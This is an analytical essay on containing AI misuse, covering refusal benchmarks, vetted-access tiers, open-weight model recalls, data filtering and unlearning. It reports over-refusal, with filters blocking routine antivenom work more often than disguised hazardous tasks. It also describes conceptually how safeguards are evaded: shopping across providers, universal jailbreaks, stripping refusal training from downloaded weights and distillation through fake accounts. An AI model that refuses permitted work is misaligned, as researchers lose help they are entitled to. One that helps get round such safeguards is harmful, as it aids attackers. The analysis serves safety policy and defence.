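A model that refused everything would score 100% on a test of refusal, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is good at recognising danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used both 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard was not obvious from the wording. Across 16 combinations of model and software from four providers, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on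 both sets.

The combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the providers differ mainly in how cautious they are, and much less in how well they tell harmful from harmless work. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters respond largely to the vocabulary of a request. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

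The comparison makes the filters look slightly worse than they are, because some of the routine tasks carried risk and the hazardous ones were designed to be hard to spot. Refusing some of the routine tasks could be reasonable. But a filter works poorly if it blocks more antivenom research than disguised toxin production.

Models from different providers also refuse in different ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that o3 tended to give flat refusals, while Claude models more often explained the refusal or offered alternatives. This affects how researchers should count refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes explicit refusals and empty or off-topic answers in its main refusal rate, and reports deflections and partial answers separately. A model trained to give safe partial answers could therefore look permissive by the main measure even if it reveals nothing dangerous.

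### Asking ten services

An attacker who is refused by one provider can try another. Suppose ten services each refuse a dangerous request 99% of the time, independently. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one answers is about 9.6%, almost ten times the 1% chance with a single service.

The services' failures are probably not independent, because the companies train on overlapping text and use similar methods. If their filters respond to the same vocabulary, as Wintermute and colleagues suspect, they may also miss the same requests. *BioTIER* found that one theme accounted for most of the requests that its four best models wrongly answered, although all four came from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues found that two similar classifiers gave more closely related scores to attacks than a classifier and a probe did. If all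 ten services failed on the same requests, the chance of getting an answer from at least one of them would be 1% instead of 9.6%.

Failures may also be linked across questions, which is worse for safety. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions. If the refusals are independent, his chance of getting all ten answers is less than one in ten billion. But if a service that fails on one question fails on all ten, his chance is still 9.6%. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

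The assumption that all ten services are equally strict is even less realistic. If nine refuse 99% of the time and the tenth, like DeepSeek-V3.1, refuses only 5.6% of the time, the chance that at least one answers is about 95%. An attacker would soon learn which service to try first. Protection therefore depends mostly on the least restrictive model that is good enough to help him.

### Refusal compared with takedown

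Refusal can prevent the first copy from being made. The Liberator's files had already spread when its publisher took them down, but if a model refuses a request, there is no answer to repost. This advantage disappears once a user gets an answer and publishes it. The text can then be copied like any other document, and the provider's later refusals don't remove it.

A provider's refusal policy applies only to its own services, not to those of its competitors. A court, by contrast, can order an unwilling host to remove a file, at least within the court's jurisdiction.

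A wrong refusal is harder to challenge than a wrong takedown. A removed post has an author and a fixed text that a court or reviewer can examine. After a refusal, there may be no answer to examine, and the user often has to guess what triggered it. But a provider can correct thousands of similar mistakes at once by retraining a classifier, while a host that has wrongly removed posts usually has to restore them one by one.

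A precise filter, like a takedown order, can draw attention to what it hides, because a refusal can show a user that he has asked about something important. If the filter also blocks harmless questions, such as ones about caterpillars, a refusal reveals much less, but only because so many people who meant no harm are refused too.

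## Restricting access to approved users

Broad filters block doctors and researchers along with everybody else. Restricting access to approved users can avoid this. A provider that knows a question about a toxin comes from a hospital laboratory can answer it and still refuse a stranger who asks the same thing. Governments have long done something similar by clearing some officials to read secret documents. If a provider or government approves the wrong person, the damage depends on whether that person received a document, a dataset or the use of a model.

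### Documents, datasets and model capabilities

Someone who receives a restricted document can copy it, pass it on or remember it. Taking the document back doesn't erase what a reader has learned, so the vetting has to be right the first time. Marking each copy differently may reveal who leaked it, which discourages leaks but doesn't reverse them. Defense Distributed screens visitors, but an approved visitor can still send the gun file to anyone.

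A more cautious dataset holder can have researchers run their analysis on its secure computer and take away only the results, so the records never leave. This works less well if researchers can train a model on the data and keep the model, because its weights will contain some of the information in the data.

The provider of a hosted model can monitor how an approved account uses it, restrict what the account may do, or close the account. Closing the account stops further use, but the user keeps any saved answers and, with enough of them, can train another model to imitate the first. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* warns that this practice, called distillation, often happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts.

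### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. The teams had produced forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread between humans.

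The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review both papers before publication. The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The science writer Zimmer quoted this advice in full in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*. In Bostrom's terms, following it would have released the idea hazard and withheld the data hazard. The board had never given such advice before and had no power to enforce it. The government accepted the advice and passed it to the journals Science and Nature, which responded cautiously but suggested they might comply, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011).

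Some scientists had good reasons to see the details. Laboratories that monitor flu in birds, for example, wanted to know which changes in the virus to look for. The official statement, which the National Academies later reprinted, said the government was working on secure access for people with a "legitimate need".

The government had no working system for restricting access before the papers came out. Somebody would have had to hold the full versions, decide who needed them and enforce the conditions in many countries. The list of readers could not be short, because places where H5N1 was circulating in poultry, such as Indonesia and Egypt, had some of the strongest claims to the information. Restricted sharing also raised a problem under American export rules, which generally exempt openly published research but might not exempt a paper sent only to selected foreigners. In February 2012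 flu specialists at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up restricted sharing quickly enough across so many legal systems, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May. Science published Fouchier's in June in a special issue, which the blog emptywheel noted was free to read.

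The lack of a sharing system was one reason for the change. Another was that most of the board thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the research. The case is therefore better evidence that governments can't improvise restricted sharing in three months than that such sharing can never work. In a statement after its March meeting, the board called the need for better ways to communicate such research "urgent" (NSABB, 2012).

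### The chance of a leak

Even a working system would have become less secure as the list of readers grew. Suppose that 100 people hold a document and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 69 holders, it is about 50%. To reduce it to 10% with 100 holders, each holder's chance of leaking the document would have to fall to about 0.105%. If each holder's 1% risk is annual, a leak among 100 holders is almost certain within ten years.

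In practice, some holders are more careful than others. Suppose 99 of them each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the document and one has a 50% chance. The chance of a leak is then about 55%, and removing that one person reduces it to about 9%. Vetting can therefore help a lot if it finds the few riskiest people, even if it doesn't make anyone else more careful. The independence assumption also fails if all the holders use the same computer system, because a single break-in could expose the document however careful they are.

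If 100 approved accounts on a hosted model each have a 1% chance of misuse in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one is misused. But a criminal can use an account only until the provider closes it, whereas a leaked document stays available in full permanently. If he gets 20 dangerous answers a day and the provider notices after three days, he has 60 answers. Halving the detection time would halve that number, but it would help little if the first answer was all he needed.

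### One model with two sets of safeguards

Instructions for attacking an unrepaired software flaw are dangerous, but defenders need them too. A security team may write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove the flaw is serious. A filter that checks only the request can't easily distinguish this team from a criminal.

In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, and its safeguards redirect requests for exploits to weaker models. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users, initially a set of US organisations. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access for security work. In November, Anthropic released the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with the same two levels of access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2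 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks on systems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users unless OpenAI has also approved their organisation for Red. The later GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red access. GPT-6 Cyber is a separate version of Astra with extra training in finding and exploiting flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that it went first to selected Red customers and that security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using it.

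The conditions below come mainly from OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood in late November and early December 2026.

| Access | Who qualifies | Who decides | What the company checks | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Anthropic, with a target of two days | Identity or business registration, and the planned work | Usage data, with exemptions for some organisations |
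| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks, up to 75 users each | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks | The above, plus evidence of past work or qualifications | As above |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users each | Anthropic, working with the US government | The above, plus authority to test such systems | As above |
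| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations doing defensive work | OpenAI | Identity, risk and intended use | Approval does not include zero data retention |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | OpenAI | The organisation, its abilities and intended use | As above |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with separate approval | OpenAI | The above, plus the customer's security setup | Additional monitoring of cyber tasks |

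Some of these checks are stronger than others. Anthropic asks for evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. For security measures such as staff background checks, however, it asks the organisation to attest that they are in place, so an honest but careless applicant could pass.

To test how much the tiers change what a user can do, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated multistage attacks, with the safeguards set for different users. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for users without approval blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

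The tiers clearly have a large effect, most of it between Defense and Red Team. But the test measured complete attacks, so four successes in 50 may understate how much a Defense account would help somebody who needs help with only one stage.

Because Anthropic releases one model in two forms, an unvetted user who gets past Fable's safeguards gains abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos users. The vetting therefore can't protect more than the public filters do. Anthropic reported that its testing had found no critical failure of this kind in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. OpenAI's design limits the damage a little, because someone who defeats Astra's safeguards still doesn't get a model with GPT-6 Cyber's extra training.

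A provider can also limit what people can do with a model instead of vetting them. Help Net Security reported that businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme if they access it through Claude Security, which scans their code and tracks repairs. This gives them much of the defensive benefit with less freedom to use the model for other purposes.

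### Access for biologists

Approval for cyber work doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards, so a stolen security account would not help much with a virus. Biologists have to apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. In September the program had enrolled only its first participants, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that other professional biologists would have to use its Opus models for now. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Anthropic retains Mythos users' data by default in biology too.

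OpenAI offers organisations two main routes to approved access. They can apply for wider use of its general models through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which asks about the organisation and its planned work. The other route is GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences, which OpenAI launched in April 2026 for a selected group of business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) listed the conditions as legitimate research, work to improve human health, and strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) adds that eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply from 11 September.

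OpenAI makes the decision in both cases. For business software, it has usually kept requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless the customer has agreed to different terms. That may be too short a period to reveal a project that develops over several months.

### Tiers for biological data

A developer could get around these programmes by training a new model on the right data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) therefore proposes controls on the data. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data could help a model acquire a dangerous ability, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily.

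Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, which would leave most biological data open and restrict only a small part. The article compared the restrictions to the rules for sensitive health records. In health research, a named scientist usually applies with a specific project, a committee or data holder approves it, and the scientist analyzes the data on a secure system that logs what users do. Applying this to pathogen data would be harder, because many institutions in different countries hold the data and a restriction at one would achieve little if another published the same records.

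*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the serious objection that the framework might have restricted much of the early pandemic research on how mutations helped the virus enter cells and avoid antibodies. People developing vaccines and treatments urgently needed that research.

Judge Warren's disparity of risk is a reason for caution here too, since a data holder can open a restricted dataset later but can't recall a public one. In a pandemic, though, a delay of weeks can also do irreversible harm. The most reasonable compromise is probably to approve vaccine developers and public health laboratories in advance, with a rule for opening data in an emergency. That would avoid the main failure of 2012, when the government began designing its system only after the papers were finished.

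Controls could also cover the specialised programs that biologists use to design proteins or analyse genes. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello at NTI|bio, a biosecurity organisation, to set access to each tool according to its risk. Controls on tools and data support each other, because restricting a tool achieves less if anyone can download the data to train another.

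### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting can fail badly when the approved person is the threat. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had access to secret centrifuge designs through his job at a Dutch engineering firm. He took them to Pakistan, and the firm couldn't get them back. The designs helped Pakistan enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

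A model provider has a better chance of limiting the damage an insider does, because it can see the insider's requests. Anthropic also caps the number of users in its upper tiers and lets organisations add only members of the team named in the application. But monitoring is weakest for the users with the most access, because an approved tester's ordinary work looks like an attack and a request for a working exploit is no reason for alarm. The provider has to know which systems the tester may test and notice when the tester targets others. OpenAI has added these checks to GPT-6 Cyber, but they depend on customers being honest about what they are authorised to test.

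A thief can also use an approved person's account without passing any checks. To get trusted access, individual OpenAI users must show government identification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also sign in with a physical security key, a small device, so a stolen password alone is not enough. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply.

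Software that connects to a model often signs in with a digital key, which a thief can copy. Anthropic's Defense tier has required customers to replace these keys at least every seven days. If somebody steals a seven-day key at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, the tier no longer accepts such keys. This removes one of the easiest things to steal, but it won't stop a thief who takes control of a computer where the user has already signed in.

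### Small and foreign institutions

Vetting tends to favour organisations that already have the right paperwork. Suppose 1,000 people apply for access, ten of them malicious, and the provider rejects nine of those ten and 20% of the honest applicants. The malicious share falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.13% of approved users, but the provider also turns away 198 honest people. If all 198 come from a group of 300 applicants at small or foreign institutions, about two-thirds of that group are denied access.

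Anthropic makes some allowance for small organisations. A security firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if its business registration is at least a year old, it has two certified testers and it can show recent work. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but not the higher tiers. A new firm or a talented amateur may therefore have weaker tools than an established competitor. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, but the subsidy doesn't change the eligibility rules.

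Foreign users can lose access no matter how good their paperwork is. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the company took both models offline to comply. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 access for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. HLTH (2026) reported in early July that Anthropic had restored access to both models.

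Defenders outside the United States had to wait while the government decided, even though attackers can strike a hospital or power company in any country. The same problem would have arisen with the H5N1 papers if the United States had kept the details from countries with outbreaks. Excluding users is easier to justify for a function that mostly helps attackers than for one that finds flaws in a user's own software.

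### Who should choose the users

In most of these programmes, a private company decides who may use a capability that could affect national security. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw cyber access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but to the same company.

Anthropic may also have a commercial interest in the decision, because it sells Claude Security and rival security firms need its approval to build products on the restricted models. It accepts applications for some products but doesn't yet allow products that let customers prompt the model directly. That rule may have good safety reasons, since a customer could use such a product to get around the vetting. Still, an outside body could better judge whether a refusal protects the public or the company's sales.

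Government control has its own problems. In June OpenAI also needed the Trump administration's approval for every customer of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Officials can weigh threats that a company doesn't know about, and courts can sometimes review their decisions. But officials can also favour political allies, or exclude foreigners for reasons unrelated to safety.

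Public institutions could share the work without making every decision. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Google DeepMind plans to work with the lab and hopes to give it trusted access to its Gemini models. Such a lab could give scientists another route to restricted tools, though relying on the companies' money might make it less willing to challenge them.

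A stronger arrangement would have a public authority set the criteria and hear appeals while the companies run the daily checks. Pharmacists work under a somewhat similar system, in which an official body licenses them and wholesalers decide whether an order looks suspicious. A model provider could still close an account quickly, but a laboratory that lost access by mistake could appeal to the authority.

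## Removing knowledge from models, and models that cannot be recalled

A provider can close an account only if the model runs on its own computers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is a published file like the Liberator's, except that each copy can also write new instructions. Meta and Microsoft have each tried to recall a model after copies got out.

### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites that host software and models, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The original link used BitTorrent, so, as with copies of the Liberator on The Pirate Bay, there was no single host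 to contact. CyberScoop reported that several such links made the model easy to get.

Takedown still had some effect. On 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright complaint about one project and other users' copies of it on the site. GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 projects, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed in the same way. One complaint therefore dealt with hundreds of copies, which the branching model doesn't allow for, but it did not affect the BitTorrent links. In June, two US senators complained that the leaked model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*).

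Microsoft acted much faster. On 15 April 2024 one of its research teams released WizardLM-2, which the team described as a family of three models. Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority. 404 Media reported that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and then reposted it on the same two sites. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, already had the largest version in service.

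One withdrawal took weeks and the other took hours, but neither erased the model, because people who follow new models download them almost immediately.

Neither case involved a known weapon hazard, so they are evidence about whether models can be recalled, but offer little evidence about harm. The withdrawals may also have deterred some casual users, but nobody counted them. Models also lose their appeal faster than gun files, because a working pistol design is still usable after ten years, while few people would choose a 2023 model today. But if an old model contains a dangerous method, that method remains usable after the model becomes unpopular.

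### A release that came two weeks late

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai would control every copy only until it released the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. The *GLM-5.3* model card says the cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

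Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model's weights went online on 28 August.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai spent the two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners. That gave a few defenders a head start but didn't remove the ability from the model. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment with Firefox browser fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiment doesn't show that criminals have done the same, but if they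 do, Z.ai can't stop them by withdrawing the model.

### Why refusals don't bind the person with the weights

The classifiers that screen a hosted model are separate programs, and someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Refusal training stays with the weights, but whoever has the weights can change them. The developer can't prevent or detect this.

A model trained to refuse to explain a method may still contain it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a finished model's behaviour, typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has.

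The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of recent open models on cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, someone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. In the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a security professor called the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

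I think refusals in open models still make misuse somewhat harder. A curious teenager who runs an unmodified model will encounter them, and many people use open models through a hosting company, which sees their requests and can add its own filters. But a single expert can remove the refusals for everyone else by publishing an altered copy.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering tries to solve the problem earlier, by keeping a model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They measured harmless biological knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge, so that nobody had to handle a real weapon recipe. The procedure was as follows:

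1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subjects to be excluded. These terms formed a blocklist.
2. A program searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of the documents in the main dataset passed and needed no further check.
3. The strong version of the filter discarded every document that failed. The weak version treated the main dataset in the same way, but for a smaller dataset that the model sees at the end of training, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.
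4. The researchers trained models on the filtered data and a comparison model on the unfiltered data, each for 550 billion tokens.

The blocklist was crude, flagging 9.36% of the smaller dataset when the classifier would discard only 4.96%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of the flagged documents were harmless. Takedown and refusal have the same problem of blocking harmless material. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

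The researchers tested the models on questions written by subject experts, after removing many that a model could answer by guesswork. In the original set, always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. In the harder of two formats, which doesn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On questions about other subjects, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the comparison model. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests may miss some of what a model loses when filtering removes 8% of its training documents.

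The researchers then tested whether the effect of filtering would last by trying to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards, which were added after training, had withstood. Those safeguards could also wear off by accident when somebody adapted a model for a harmless purpose, but such adaptation did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

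This is still modest in absolute terms, since the retraining text amounted to about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and anyone able to retrain a model briefly can probably afford to continue. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be getting good training text. The fairly harmless collection and test questions for their own experiment reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might need scarcer expertise. Filtering would then protect a model best if such material were also hard to obtain, which the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels are meant to achieve.

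### Text that the user supplies

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that somebody includes in its prompt, even if it lacks the facts itself. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary.

Filtering therefore doesn't stop a model from explaining a manual that somebody has saved. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text could use it without the model, so the model's extra help is probably limited. This repeats the availability argument, which is weaker for a novice who has the text but doesn't understand it.

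This weakness also makes takedown more useful, because a model that never learned a method can't recall it once the page that supplied it is gone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could filter the model's training data and then connect approved users to a restricted database. The dangerous details would stay out of the weights, so someone who stole the weights would not get them.

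Filtering seems to work better on precise facts than on general behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on any particular knowledge, while knowledge of a scientific method comes from a small set of documents. If so, weapon designs are a good target for filtering.

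The result is much less certain to apply to today's best models. The filtered models were small, were tested only on multiple-choice questions, and were less capable than other open models of their size. A model that reasons well might work out a missing step from the biology that the filter left in, as Morland and the Nth Country physicists did with physics. The experiment couldn't test this, because models this weak can't reconstruct much.

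### What unlearning is supposed to remove

Filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a large model is expensive. Developers would therefore like a way to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that people expect unlearning to serve several aims, and that a method that achieves one may not achieve the others.

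Deleting a device's manual from a model means removing the manual's influence, so that the model is as it would have been had it never trained on it. The sure way to do this is to retrain from scratch without it. Even then, the model may still be able to explain the device if 30 other documents described it. Deletion makes more sense for a person who wants their medical record removed, since that record may exist in only one place.

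Removing knowledge means that the model can no longer supply the method, regardless of where it learned it. Containment requires this, but deciding what to remove is hard because the chemistry in the manual is also in textbooks. If a developer removes too little, the method is still recoverable, but removing too much leaves a model that can't help a chemistry student. Removal is also hard to verify, because a wrong answer may mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the test failed to bring it out.

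A model whose output is suppressed doesn't write the instructions, even if its weights still contain the knowledge needed to write them. This can be enough for a hosted model, since the provider controls the weights and can watch for failures. With an open model, other people have their own copies of the weights, including that knowledge.

Later evidence suggests that most unlearning methods suppress knowledge more than they remove it. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2025 and found the methods vulnerable to attack, prone to serious side effects and difficult to evaluate. They also compared their filter with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful examples while leaving its processing of harmless ones alone. Before any retraining, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions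 and slightly worse in the harder format, but it failed much sooner under retraining.

One clear advantage of circuit breaking was that it made the models bad at using hazardous text even when the text was supplied to them. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood every attack.

The researchers also tried training models on false biology, hoping that wrong facts would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This had no convincing advantage over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject. They think the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better.

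### Testing for the worst case

Because nobody can recall open weights, the developer has to find the dangers before release, including those that appear only after someone else alters the model. OpenAI tried to do this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker and retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they also let it browse the web.

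The altered model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. It might slightly increase the biology capabilities available from open models, but it didn't advance the frontier much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

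This test is better than counting how often the original model refuses dangerous questions, because it measures what the model can do once the refusals are gone. It also measures marginal risk by comparing the model with the open models people already have. That comparison alone could let through a long series of small increases in risk, but the test also compares the model with a fixed level such as "High", which guards against this as long as the developer doesn't move the level.

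The test also covers only the methods available in August 2025. A technique discovered in 2028 will work on the same weights, whereas OpenAI could respond to a new attack on a hosted model by changing or withdrawing the model. A worst-case study can therefore show that a known attack fails, but it gives only a lower limit on what the released model might eventually do. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, because it wanted to release the model.

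### How far behind open models are

Refusals on hosted models can contain the newest abilities only until the best open models catch up, which in practice takes months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so the overall gap isn't steadily closing.

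Cyber ability has followed a different course. In July 2026 AISI compared two leading Chinese open models with closed models that performed about as well:

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

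DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than a weaker closed model released seven months earlier, so it has no clear equivalent on that test. Through most of 2025, AISI measured open models as six to ten months behind closed ones. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

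### What a few months are worth

Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability and its provider blocks every request to use it. If open models lag four months behind hosted ones, the people the provider turned away will be able to use an open model with the same ability in about four months. A safeguard that exists only on hosted models therefore delays access to the ability but doesn't prevent it.

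How much protection this gives depends mostly on how many people switch. Let *b* be the share of malicious users that the hosted safeguard stops, *s* the share of those who move to an open model once it is good enough, *L* the lag and *T* the whole period. The average share stopped is

*b*(1 − *s*(1 − *L*/*T*)).

If *b* is 90%, *T* is two years (both invented values), and the lag is four months, the safeguard stops an average of 82.5% of malicious users when one in ten switches, 52.5% when half do, and 15% when all do. Lengthening the lag to seven months raises the 52.5% to about 58%. Whether users are casual and stay or are determined and switch makes a much larger difference.

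Hardware requirements currently deter some people from running these models. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer usually has, although people can also rent computers. This obstacle is also shrinking. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

The value of the delay also depends on what defenders can do with it. AISI calls it a "preparation time" for cyber defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good open one. Four months is long enough to repair a lot of software but much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine in the ordinary way. The delay therefore protects less against a new biological weapon, unless defenders can use it for something quicker, such as screening DNA orders.

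### Why one hazard may not follow the average

The four-month figure is an average over many abilities, and a person who wants help with a particular attack needs only some of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, to be similar overall to a closed model from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, compared with four months on AISI's short cyber tasks. Both figures could be right, because the organisations tested different things.

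Developers can also close the gap in one skill quickly without closing it in others. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4% at turning flaws into attacks, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. All of that gain came from later training. A lag measured in June could therefore have been badly out of date for that skill by August.

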